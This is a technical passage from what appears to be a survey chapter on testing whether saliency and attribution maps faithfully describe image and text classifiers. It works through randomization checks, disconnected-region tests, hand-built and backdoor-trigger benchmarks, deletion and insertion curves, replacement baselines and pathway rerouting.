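*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes much of the noise that inflates gradient methods' scores. It also randomizes the layers from the input upward, so that the trained lower layers no longer preserve structure. With the averaging, gradient methods scored worse and guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain a small part of the differences. Averaging also tests a smoothed version of each method instead of the method itself.

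The second repair avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures its relative rise when the whole network is randomized:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random map})-\xi(\text{trained map})}{\xi(\text{trained map})}$$

The test assumes that a faithful map of a random network will be more disordered. A method whose maps are noisy both before and after randomization gets no credit for the noise. However, a histogram ignores position, so if randomization moved every high score from the dog to the grass, the entropy could stay the same and the method would appear not to have reacted.

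Binder and colleagues rightly suggest using randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, and never to rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise call both randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. Even for the yes-or-no test, the tester should first confirm that the randomization changed the logit.

### Disconnecting part of the image

The argument about ignored inputs also implies that if an input part has no route to a logit, its correct attribution for that logit is exactly zero.

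*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduces a test called DiFull, which arranges several images in a grid, processes each one separately, and connects each class's output to only one of them. The other images cannot affect that output, so any score a method gives them is unjustified.

A network with two regions and a single feature map shows how the test works. The activations are $A_L=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_L)$ on the left and $A_R=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_R)$ on the right. The logit for "cat" reads only the left region:

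$$f_{\text{cat}}=3A_L$$

The input is $(2,5)$, so the logit is 6. The tester first replaces the 5 on the right with 9 and checks that the logit has exactly the same bits. It should, because the program multiplies the same two numbers as before. If any bit differs, the regions aren't fully disconnected. A normalization layer that averages over the whole grid could cause this, for example. Only then does the tester look at the maps:

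| Method | Map at (2, 5) | Map at (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Occlusion, baseline value 0 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | (3, 7.5) | (3, 13.5) |
| Layer-CAM | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| RISE, in expectation | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |

Grad-CAM gives its highest score to the region that can't affect the logit. It averages the gradients 3 and 0 to get 1.5 and multiplies both activations by that average. Layer-CAM avoids this error by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

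RISE gives the right region a score of 3 because it averages the output over masks that keep that region, and half of those masks also keep the left. Its expected map stays the same when the right region changes, so it would pass a test that checks only for an unchanged map but fail one that requires a score of zero. Subtracting the average output over all masks, which is also 3, gives expected scores of $(3,0)$, though with a finite number of masks some noise would remain on the right.

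Randomization is also more precise in this setting, because the tester can check the scores directly without a similarity measure. If the tester replaces the weight 3 with −0.7, the gradient map should become $(-0.7,0)$, so the left score must change and the right score must stay exactly zero.

Assigning zero attribution to the disconnected image is still a weak requirement. Guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP meet it because a missing connection blocks their signals too. The test does not measure how they divide credit within the connected image, where their attributions barely depend on the class.

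### Setting the weights by hand

A weakness of benchmarks that train a network on designed data is that the network may not learn the intended rule. The espresso classifier of Yona and Greenfeld was about 77% accurate, so in many pictures it must have used something other than the right object, or used that object badly. If a map highlights the baboon in one of those pictures, it may be right about what the network used.

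Zhang and colleagues introduced AttributionLab in 2023. They design the data and set the network's weights by hand, so they know which inputs the network uses.

Two small networks show what this knowledge settles and what it leaves open. Each has two inputs that are either 0 or 1, and both inputs are 1. The first network outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, and the second outputs 1 if at least one is on:

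$$\text{AND}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad \text{OR}=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$$

| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The gradient and occlusion miss both inputs of the OR network, although the network uses both. Removing either one has no effect because the other is enough. This is a failure if an attribution map is supposed to list the inputs used, but correct if it is supposed to predict the effect of removing one input. A tester who knows every weight therefore knows which inputs matter, but not what their scores should be.

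### Planting a trigger or a shape

BackX, a backdoor-based benchmark that Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, controls what a trained network responds to. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the network assign a chosen class whenever a particular mark, the trigger, appears in the image. Adding the trigger switches the prediction to that class, so an attribution for the class should highlight the trigger.

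This can be tested by replacement. Suppose the logit of the chosen class is 2 without the trigger and 12 with it, so the trigger accounts for a rise of 10. Other pixels may still deserve nonzero scores, because the remaining 2 may come from the rest of the picture and the rise may depend on what surrounds the trigger. Using the clean image as the baseline avoids the first problem, because the attribution then explains only the difference between the two images, and all the pixels outside the trigger equal their baseline values.

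XAI-TRIS, by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), trains networks on images in which small shapes made of four blocks determine the class. One task is linear, and the others require the network to combine features non-linearly, for example by recognising a shape in any position and rotation. Across three architectures, popular attribution methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors at highlighting the shapes.

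That result is only limited evidence against faithfulness, because XAI-TRIS defines the correct answer from the data and not from the network. Suppose that one pixel contains signal plus noise, $x_1=s+n$, and a background pixel contains only the noise, $x_2=n$. The best classifier computes $x_1-x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. A faithful gradient map is $(1,-1)$, but the benchmark would count the score for $x_2$ as an error because $x_2$ alone contains no information about the class. XAI-TRIS is a good test of whether a heatmap shows scientists where the informative features are, but it can reject maps that correctly describe the model.

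### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

A failure on a built model shows that a method isn't faithful in general. Whether the failure matters for a particular trained network depends on whether that network has the feature that caused it.

Grad-CAM's failure is a case where it may not be. In many image networks, including ResNet and the MobileNetV2 of the crop study, the last convolutional layer leads to an average over all positions, followed by one linear layer. In the example with two regions, this gives

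$$f=3\times\frac{A_L+A_R}{2}$$

At $(2,5)$ the logit is 10.5, and the gradient is 1.5 at both positions. Grad-CAM again returns $(3,7.5)$, but now the map is exactly right, since the regions contribute 3 and 7.5. Averaging the gradients doesn't change them when they are equal. VGG-16's fully connected layers treat each position differently, so the error can return in that network.

A pass on a hand-built network generalizes less well to ordinary classifiers than a failure does. In an ordinary photo classifier, almost every pixel has some path to every logit, and it is hard to determine how much each one contributes. Hand-built networks are also usually much smaller than trained ones, so they may lack the depth at which LRP maps converge or gradients become noisy. BackX and the tasks of Yona and Greenfeld use trained networks, so they are closer to ordinary use, but their designers know less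 about the correct map.

Some ordinary models have inputs whose correct attribution is exactly zero. Masked padding tokens in a batch of texts are an example, because no other token can attend to them. A tester can replace a padding token with an arbitrary word, leave the mask unchanged, and check that the logits are bit-identical. If they are, any nonzero score for that token is an error. This test runs on the same trained model that people will use.

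## Replacing parts of the input and measuring the output

Replacing a masked padding token should have exactly zero effect on the output, but such exact predictions are rare. For most parts of an input, a tester can predict only that replacing high-scoring parts should change the output more than replacing low-scoring ones. This prediction can be tested on any classifier without knowing its weights, so such tests have become the standard way to compare attribution methods. However, their results depend heavily on what the tester substitutes for the original parts.

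### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, the tester starts with the whole input and replaces its parts with the baseline value one at a time, from highest-scoring to lowest, recording the output at every step. If the map ranks the parts well, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts with baseline values everywhere and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

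Suppose that four patches contribute 5, 3, 2 and 0 to a logit of 10, that the logit is simply their sum, and that the baseline value removes a patch's contribution. For a map that ranks the patches correctly, the logits are:

| Patches replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

For the upper row, averaging the logits at the two ends of each step gives 7.5, 3.5, 1 and 0. Their mean, 3, is the area under the deletion curve. The area is 7 for the lower row and averages 5 for a random order. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) measures faithfulness as the gap between the areas for the upper and lower rows, which is 4 here.

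The insertion curve requires no further runs. Restoring only the top patch produces the same image as replacing the other three, so the insertion curve is the lower row read backwards: 0, 5, 8, 10, 10. This holds for any network if both curves use the same baseline value. Computing both curves separately also checks the evaluation code, because matching points come from identical inputs and their outputs must be bit-identical if the batch size and kernels are fixed.

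Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, defined earlier, each use a single point from these curves. With one patch in the set, comprehensiveness is $10-5=5$, and sufficiency is also 5 because the top patch alone gives a logit of 5. Both depend on the size of the set, so Hase, Xie and Bansal average them over several sizes in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens for sufficiency, and remove the same shares for comprehensiveness.

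The tester must also decide how to rank negative scores. If three parts contribute 5, 3 and −4, and the map assigns them exactly these scores, ranking by signed score gives areas of −1 and 5, a gap of 6. Kakati and Puhan rank by absolute value, which reduces the gap to 1.33 because removing the −4 early pushes the logit back up. The map is correct in both cases, so scores from studies with different ranking rules aren't comparable.

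### Replacements that change nothing

If a pixel is already black, replacing it with a black baseline value changes no bit of the input, so the output stays the same and the tester learns nothing about the pixel. For example, a network that detects darkness might compute $f(x)=1-x$ for a pixel of brightness $x$. At $x=0$, the output is 1. Replacing the pixel with black leaves the output at 1, but replacing it with white ($x=1$) lowers the output to 0.

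Testers can address this by repeating the test with another baseline value and comparing the input's bytes before and after each step, so that unchanged parts can be counted separately. Each extra value requires another full set of runs and has its own weakness. Replacing a part with the mean colour changes nothing if the part already has that colour, and blurring hardly changes a clear sky. If the results differ between baseline values, the tester still has to decide which to trust.

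Redundant evidence can hide an effect as well, as in the earlier OR network. With a baseline value of 0, replacing either input of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ leaves the output at 1, while replacing both lowers it to 0. A deletion curve can reveal this because it removes parts cumulatively. Suppose there is a third input, which the network ignores:

| Order | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
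|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |

The deletion test gives a better score to the map that ranks both useful inputs above the useless one. The insertion test gives both maps the same score, because one copy of the evidence is enough to restore the output.

Detecting redundancy reliably requires replacing groups of parts. The Shapley value does this for every possible group and gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, but it needs the large amount of computation described earlier. Hase and colleagues instead searched directly for the sets of words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Given equal compute, their parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat a random search, and it led the next-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Such a search optimises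 the same measure used to evaluate it, which can produce misleading maps, as the rerouting experiments below show.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with black squares or a sentence full of mask tokens is unlike anything in most classifiers' training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange and not because information is missing. Hase and colleagues find this objection unconvincing. They argue that for a given trained network, replacing the features clearly caused the output to change, and that a network trained on such inputs would be a different network.

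Their own objection is that an importance score can mostly reflect chance, when people expect it to reflect what a network learned from its data. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the only word with a mask token always leaves the same input, a lone mask, which was not in the training data. The classifier's output for that input depends largely on the initial weights and the random seed. Suppose that two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give the lone mask 0.5 and 0.9. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 for one network and 0.05 for the other, even if both give the same output for every real word.

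This is a good reason not to read the scores in the usual way. On the functional view, they still correctly describe how two different functions respond to a mask, but few users want to know that.

There are several ways to make the altered inputs more familiar to the network, and all of them cost something.

The most drastic approach is to retrain the network. In ROAR, a benchmark proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, the tester removes the top-ranked parts from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Comparing five attribution methods at five removal levels takes 25 training runs. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR can't evaluate a single map, only a large set of maps together. It also measures new networks instead of the one being explained, which can make the results very misleading when inputs are redundant.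 For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in the data and the original network uses only $x_1$, a new network trained without $x_1$ can learn from $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so the correct map gets a poor score.

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD in 2022 to avoid retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the gap is harder to recognise. Since the neighbours may be missing too, the tester has to solve a system of linear equations for every altered image. The fill can also restore what the tester meant to remove. A pixel removed from an even blue sky is replaced with almost the same blue, so the test again shows little effect. The method relies on neighbouring values being similar, so it doesn't work for words.

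Attention masking needs no fill, because it prevents the other tokens in a transformer from attending to the removed ones. It takes little compute and is, in the view of Poolpol and colleagues, the most principled option, but it works only for networks built on attention. An input with missing tokens can also be unfamiliar to the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested this in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, using Gemma-2b, a small language model, to classify film-review sentences. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. With the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model, attention masking put between 63% and 81% of the sentences out of distribution, depending on the attribution method, while mask tokens put at least 93% out of distribution.

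To address this, they train a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the text by filling gaps with words that suit a requested class. They mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution map ranks highest and have the editor fill them to change the prediction. They then mask another 10% at a time until the prediction flips or half the tokens are masked. A map is better if the editor needs to replace fewer tokens. Only 1% to 11% of the edited sentences were out of distribution.

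Rewriting the input requires a capable second model, which is slow on long texts and may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. Rewriting also measures something different from removal. Deleting "superb" only removes evidence for the class, while changing it to "dreadful" also adds evidence against it.

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3% of altered sentences counted as out of distribution, whatever the replacement. This doesn't show that mask tokens are harmless after fine-tuning. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual text, and their detector relies on that same model's likelihoods. On the fine-tuned model's film-review sentences, integrated gradients did no better than random scores. Both needed about 45% of the tokens, while the gradient's size needed about 34%. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh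 approximated the integral with only five steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, which may explain the poor result.

Finally, developers can train the classifier itself on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text that kept the label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. A tester can then check a single map on the same network that people use, which ROAR doesn't allow. The method doubles the number of inputs per batch, and developers have to choose it before training. Retraining an existing classifier this way produces a new network, whose maps may not be right for the old one. Hase and colleagues don't claim that this training completely removes the influence of the random seed.

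### How the replacement changes the ranking

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues compared four replacements on the same maps. As reported earlier, black fill nearly hid Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order. Their "black" was ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans, and their "white" was equally extreme. They also tried each scan's own darkest value. The areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better, were:

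| Order | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM, which multiplies activations by gradients position by position, goes from slightly worse than random to clearly better. Filling with the scan's darkest value separates the methods almost as well as attention masking, so the problem with black fill seems to be that its value is impossible in a scan, not that it is dark. But part of that separation may be an artefact. Much of a breast scan is dark background, and replacing it with the darkest value changes little, so many steps in a random order have little effect.

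The test also favours methods that use the class, because it follows the network's confidence in one class, and this puts attention rollout at a disadvantage because it ignores the class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-independent versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't cancel. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat attention rollout when it used the class (an area of 0.336 against 0.413, where lower is better) but did worse when it didn't (0.475).

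They suggest that part of the class-specific methods' advantage comes from access to the class rather than from how they compute a map. That is probably right, but the whole rise of 0.139 can't be attributed to the class, because taking absolute gradients also changes Grad-CAM in other ways. For a doctor who asks why the network predicted "malignant", using the class is a legitimate advantage.

Kakati and Puhan tested a larger sample and a stronger classifier. Their method, MambaLIFT, explains VMamba, an image network that scans the picture in four directions and carries a running state along each scan. MambaLIFT takes the difference between the image's logit and a reference image's logit and divides it among the pixels. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with mean-colour replacement, the gap between the two areas on the smaller of two networks was 4.16 for MambaLIFT, 3.88 for MambaLRP and 0.01 for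 random scores. On the larger network, MambaLIFT led MambaLRP by 0.09. With blurred replacement, the lead nearly disappeared. Its 95% interval was 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller network and −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger one. The order of the two methods didn't reverse, but the claim that MambaLIFT is better holds only for mean-colour replacement.

Tuning may explain some of this. Kakati and Puhan chose the settings for both methods by their scores under mean-colour replacement on a separate set of images. They tried 15 combinations of settings for MambaLIFT and five for MambaLRP, so MambaLIFT had more chances to fit that test.

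Some attribution methods also require choosing a baseline of their own. On the smaller network, integrated gradients had a gap of 0.42 with a mean-colour baseline and 2.54 with the average over four noise baselines. The baseline that matched the replacement did far worse, although one might expect it to do best. The reference image matters just as much for MambaLIFT. In a version with simpler rules for convolutions, its maps for a black reference and a mean-colour reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11, although both sets of scores added up to about 8.9 on average.

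Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, asked whether a heatmap could justify a detector's verdict that a product-review photo is AI-generated. They measured how far the detector's logit falls, on average, as one removes regions in order of score, and subtracted the same figure for a random map. On an early version of their detector, changing the replacement from blur to the mean colour of each channel reversed the sign for all three methods that score connected regions:

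| Method | Advantage over random, blur | Advantage over random, channel mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single regions | −0.76 (−2.59 to 0.42) | 2.36 (−0.15 to 6.56) |
| Smallest sufficient region | −1.06 (−3.73 to 0.67) | 0.78 (−0.30 to 2.27) |
| Combination of maps | −0.84 (−2.93 to 0.57) | 1.80 (−0.46 to 5.42) |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because every 95% interval includes zero. In the channel-mean run, the method that scores single regions beat the random map on only 53 of 120 images, so its positive average came from a few extreme images. The detector had also classified 96 of 100 locally edited photos as real, and when the output is nearly constant, any deletion test has little change to measure.

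On a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one on edited photos and 8 did on fully generated ones. Kuturin and colleagues ran this test only with blur, which favours occlusion because their version of occlusion also uses blur. Occlusion and RISE led on both sets, and attention rollout came third. No variant of Grad-CAM beat the random map, although Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on the MRI scans. The rankings therefore depend on the network as well as the replacement. The test is also limited because the detector has a single output, so there is no second class on which a class-blind method such as rollout could fail.

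### Restoring the output by another route

An insertion test checks whether the restored parts bring back the output. They may bring it back through different neurons from those that produced it in the first place, which Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call pathway rerouting. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show it:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad f=h_1+h_2$$

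| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0), only $x_1$ restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), only $x_2$ restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), nothing restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A map that ranks $x_1$ first has the best possible insertion curve (0, 1, 1). But the output after the first step comes entirely from $h_2$, which is inactive on the original input.

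To test whether this happens in real networks, Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which optimises the insertion score directly. EQO uses five soft masks of different sizes, which replace between 10% and 90% of the image. It adjusts each mask to raise the target logit while keeping the prescribed share of the pixels. Each mask must fit inside the next larger one, and the attribution map is the average of the five.

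They then measured whether the insertion score depended on the original computation. In the network's last block of feature maps, they set one feature map at a time to zero, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability for the original picture had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those feature maps switched off and computed

$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion area with the supporting feature maps off}}{\text{insertion area with all feature maps on}}$$

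A high $\rho$ means that most of the score survives without the feature maps that supported the original prediction. On 3,000 ImageNet pictures, the results for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

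EQO has by far the best insertion score, yet 82% of it remains after the selected feature maps are switched off (79% on VGG-16). The corresponding ratios for the eleven existing methods that Zhang and McMillan tested were between about 0.34 and 0.46, which is unremarkable because the procedure lowers the ratio for the complete, unaltered picture to about 0.5. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen feature maps on VGG-16 left the scores almost unchanged, so the effect doesn't come merely from damaging the network.

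A tester might have noticed the problem from EQO's deletion score, which is the worst in the table. But a tester who looked only at the gap between the two areas would have missed it, because EQO's gap of 0.64 looks better than Grad-CAM's 0.42.

Zhang and McMillan also compared the activations directly. In the last block of VGG-16, the mean squared difference from the original activations was 3.62 for EQO and between 0.57 and 1.17 for the existing methods. Cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activations, was less informative. It was 0.34 for EQO and 0.26 for integrated gradients, whose top-ranked pixels barely restored the output. A large internal deviation therefore suggests rerouting only when the insertion score is also high.

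In one test, Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on a black picture once for each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network didn't already predict. ResNet-50 assigned the requested class to the altered picture in 97% of runs, and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, did so in 99.5%. A black picture contains no evidence for any of these classes. The masks could still draw patterns on it because the replacement value was zero after normalisation, which usually represents the mean colour rather than black. If the replacement value had been the same black as the picture, no mask could have changed the input.

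ClipGrad, the proposed remedy, alters the gradients while EQO adjusts its masks. Its strictest version discards any part of a gradient that would push an activation further from its value on the original picture. This reduced the share of black pictures turned into the requested class to 0.1% and brought $\rho$ back into the normal range, while insertion scores on ImageNet stayed slightly above those of existing methods. A looser version only stops activations from falling below their original values. One measure isn't enough to judge it, because on VGG-16 it had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.42 but still turned 95% of the black pictures into the requested class.

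The measure $\rho$ also has limits. Setting a feature map to zero can give the later layers inputs they never received in training, just as black fill can for the whole network. For DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan hid supporting patches instead of feature maps, and the ratio was 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for AttnLRP, which doesn't optimise insertion. The evidence for rerouting on that network therefore comes from the activations and the black pictures.

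### What a good curve leaves open

Whether rerouting makes a map unfaithful depends on the definition of faithfulness. In the two-neuron network, the output equals $x_1$ for all four inputs in the table, so a map that credits only $x_1$ is right on the functional view. On the computational view it is incomplete, because the original output came from $h_1$, which is active only when both inputs are on. The functional view justifies EQO's maps less well. If masks can make the network assign a black picture to any class, a high insertion score may come from the masks' shapes rather than the content of the pixels they keep.

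EQO is an extreme case, and the existing methods for convolutional networks show no sign of the same fault by this measure. Using insertion scores to train or select attribution methods is dangerous, because the most misleading maps scored highest in these experiments.

A method can have good curves and still misdescribe a network's internals, even without any rerouting. MambaLIFT had the largest gap of any method tested with mean-colour replacement. Besides scoring pixels, it divides the logit difference among the network's internal mechanisms. On the smaller network, it assigned 30% of the difference to the memory that carries information along each scan. Kakati and Puhan then prevented that memory from passing on any difference between the picture and the reference. The logit rose by 29% of the logit difference, whereas MambaLIFT's figure implied a 30% fall.

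A good curve is evidence that a map's ranking identifies parts of the input that control the output, but only for the chosen replacement and the altered inputs along the curve. It does not show which neurons produced the original output or how they combined information from the input. Testing claims about those neurons requires separate experiments that replace activations inside the network and check the claims' predictions.
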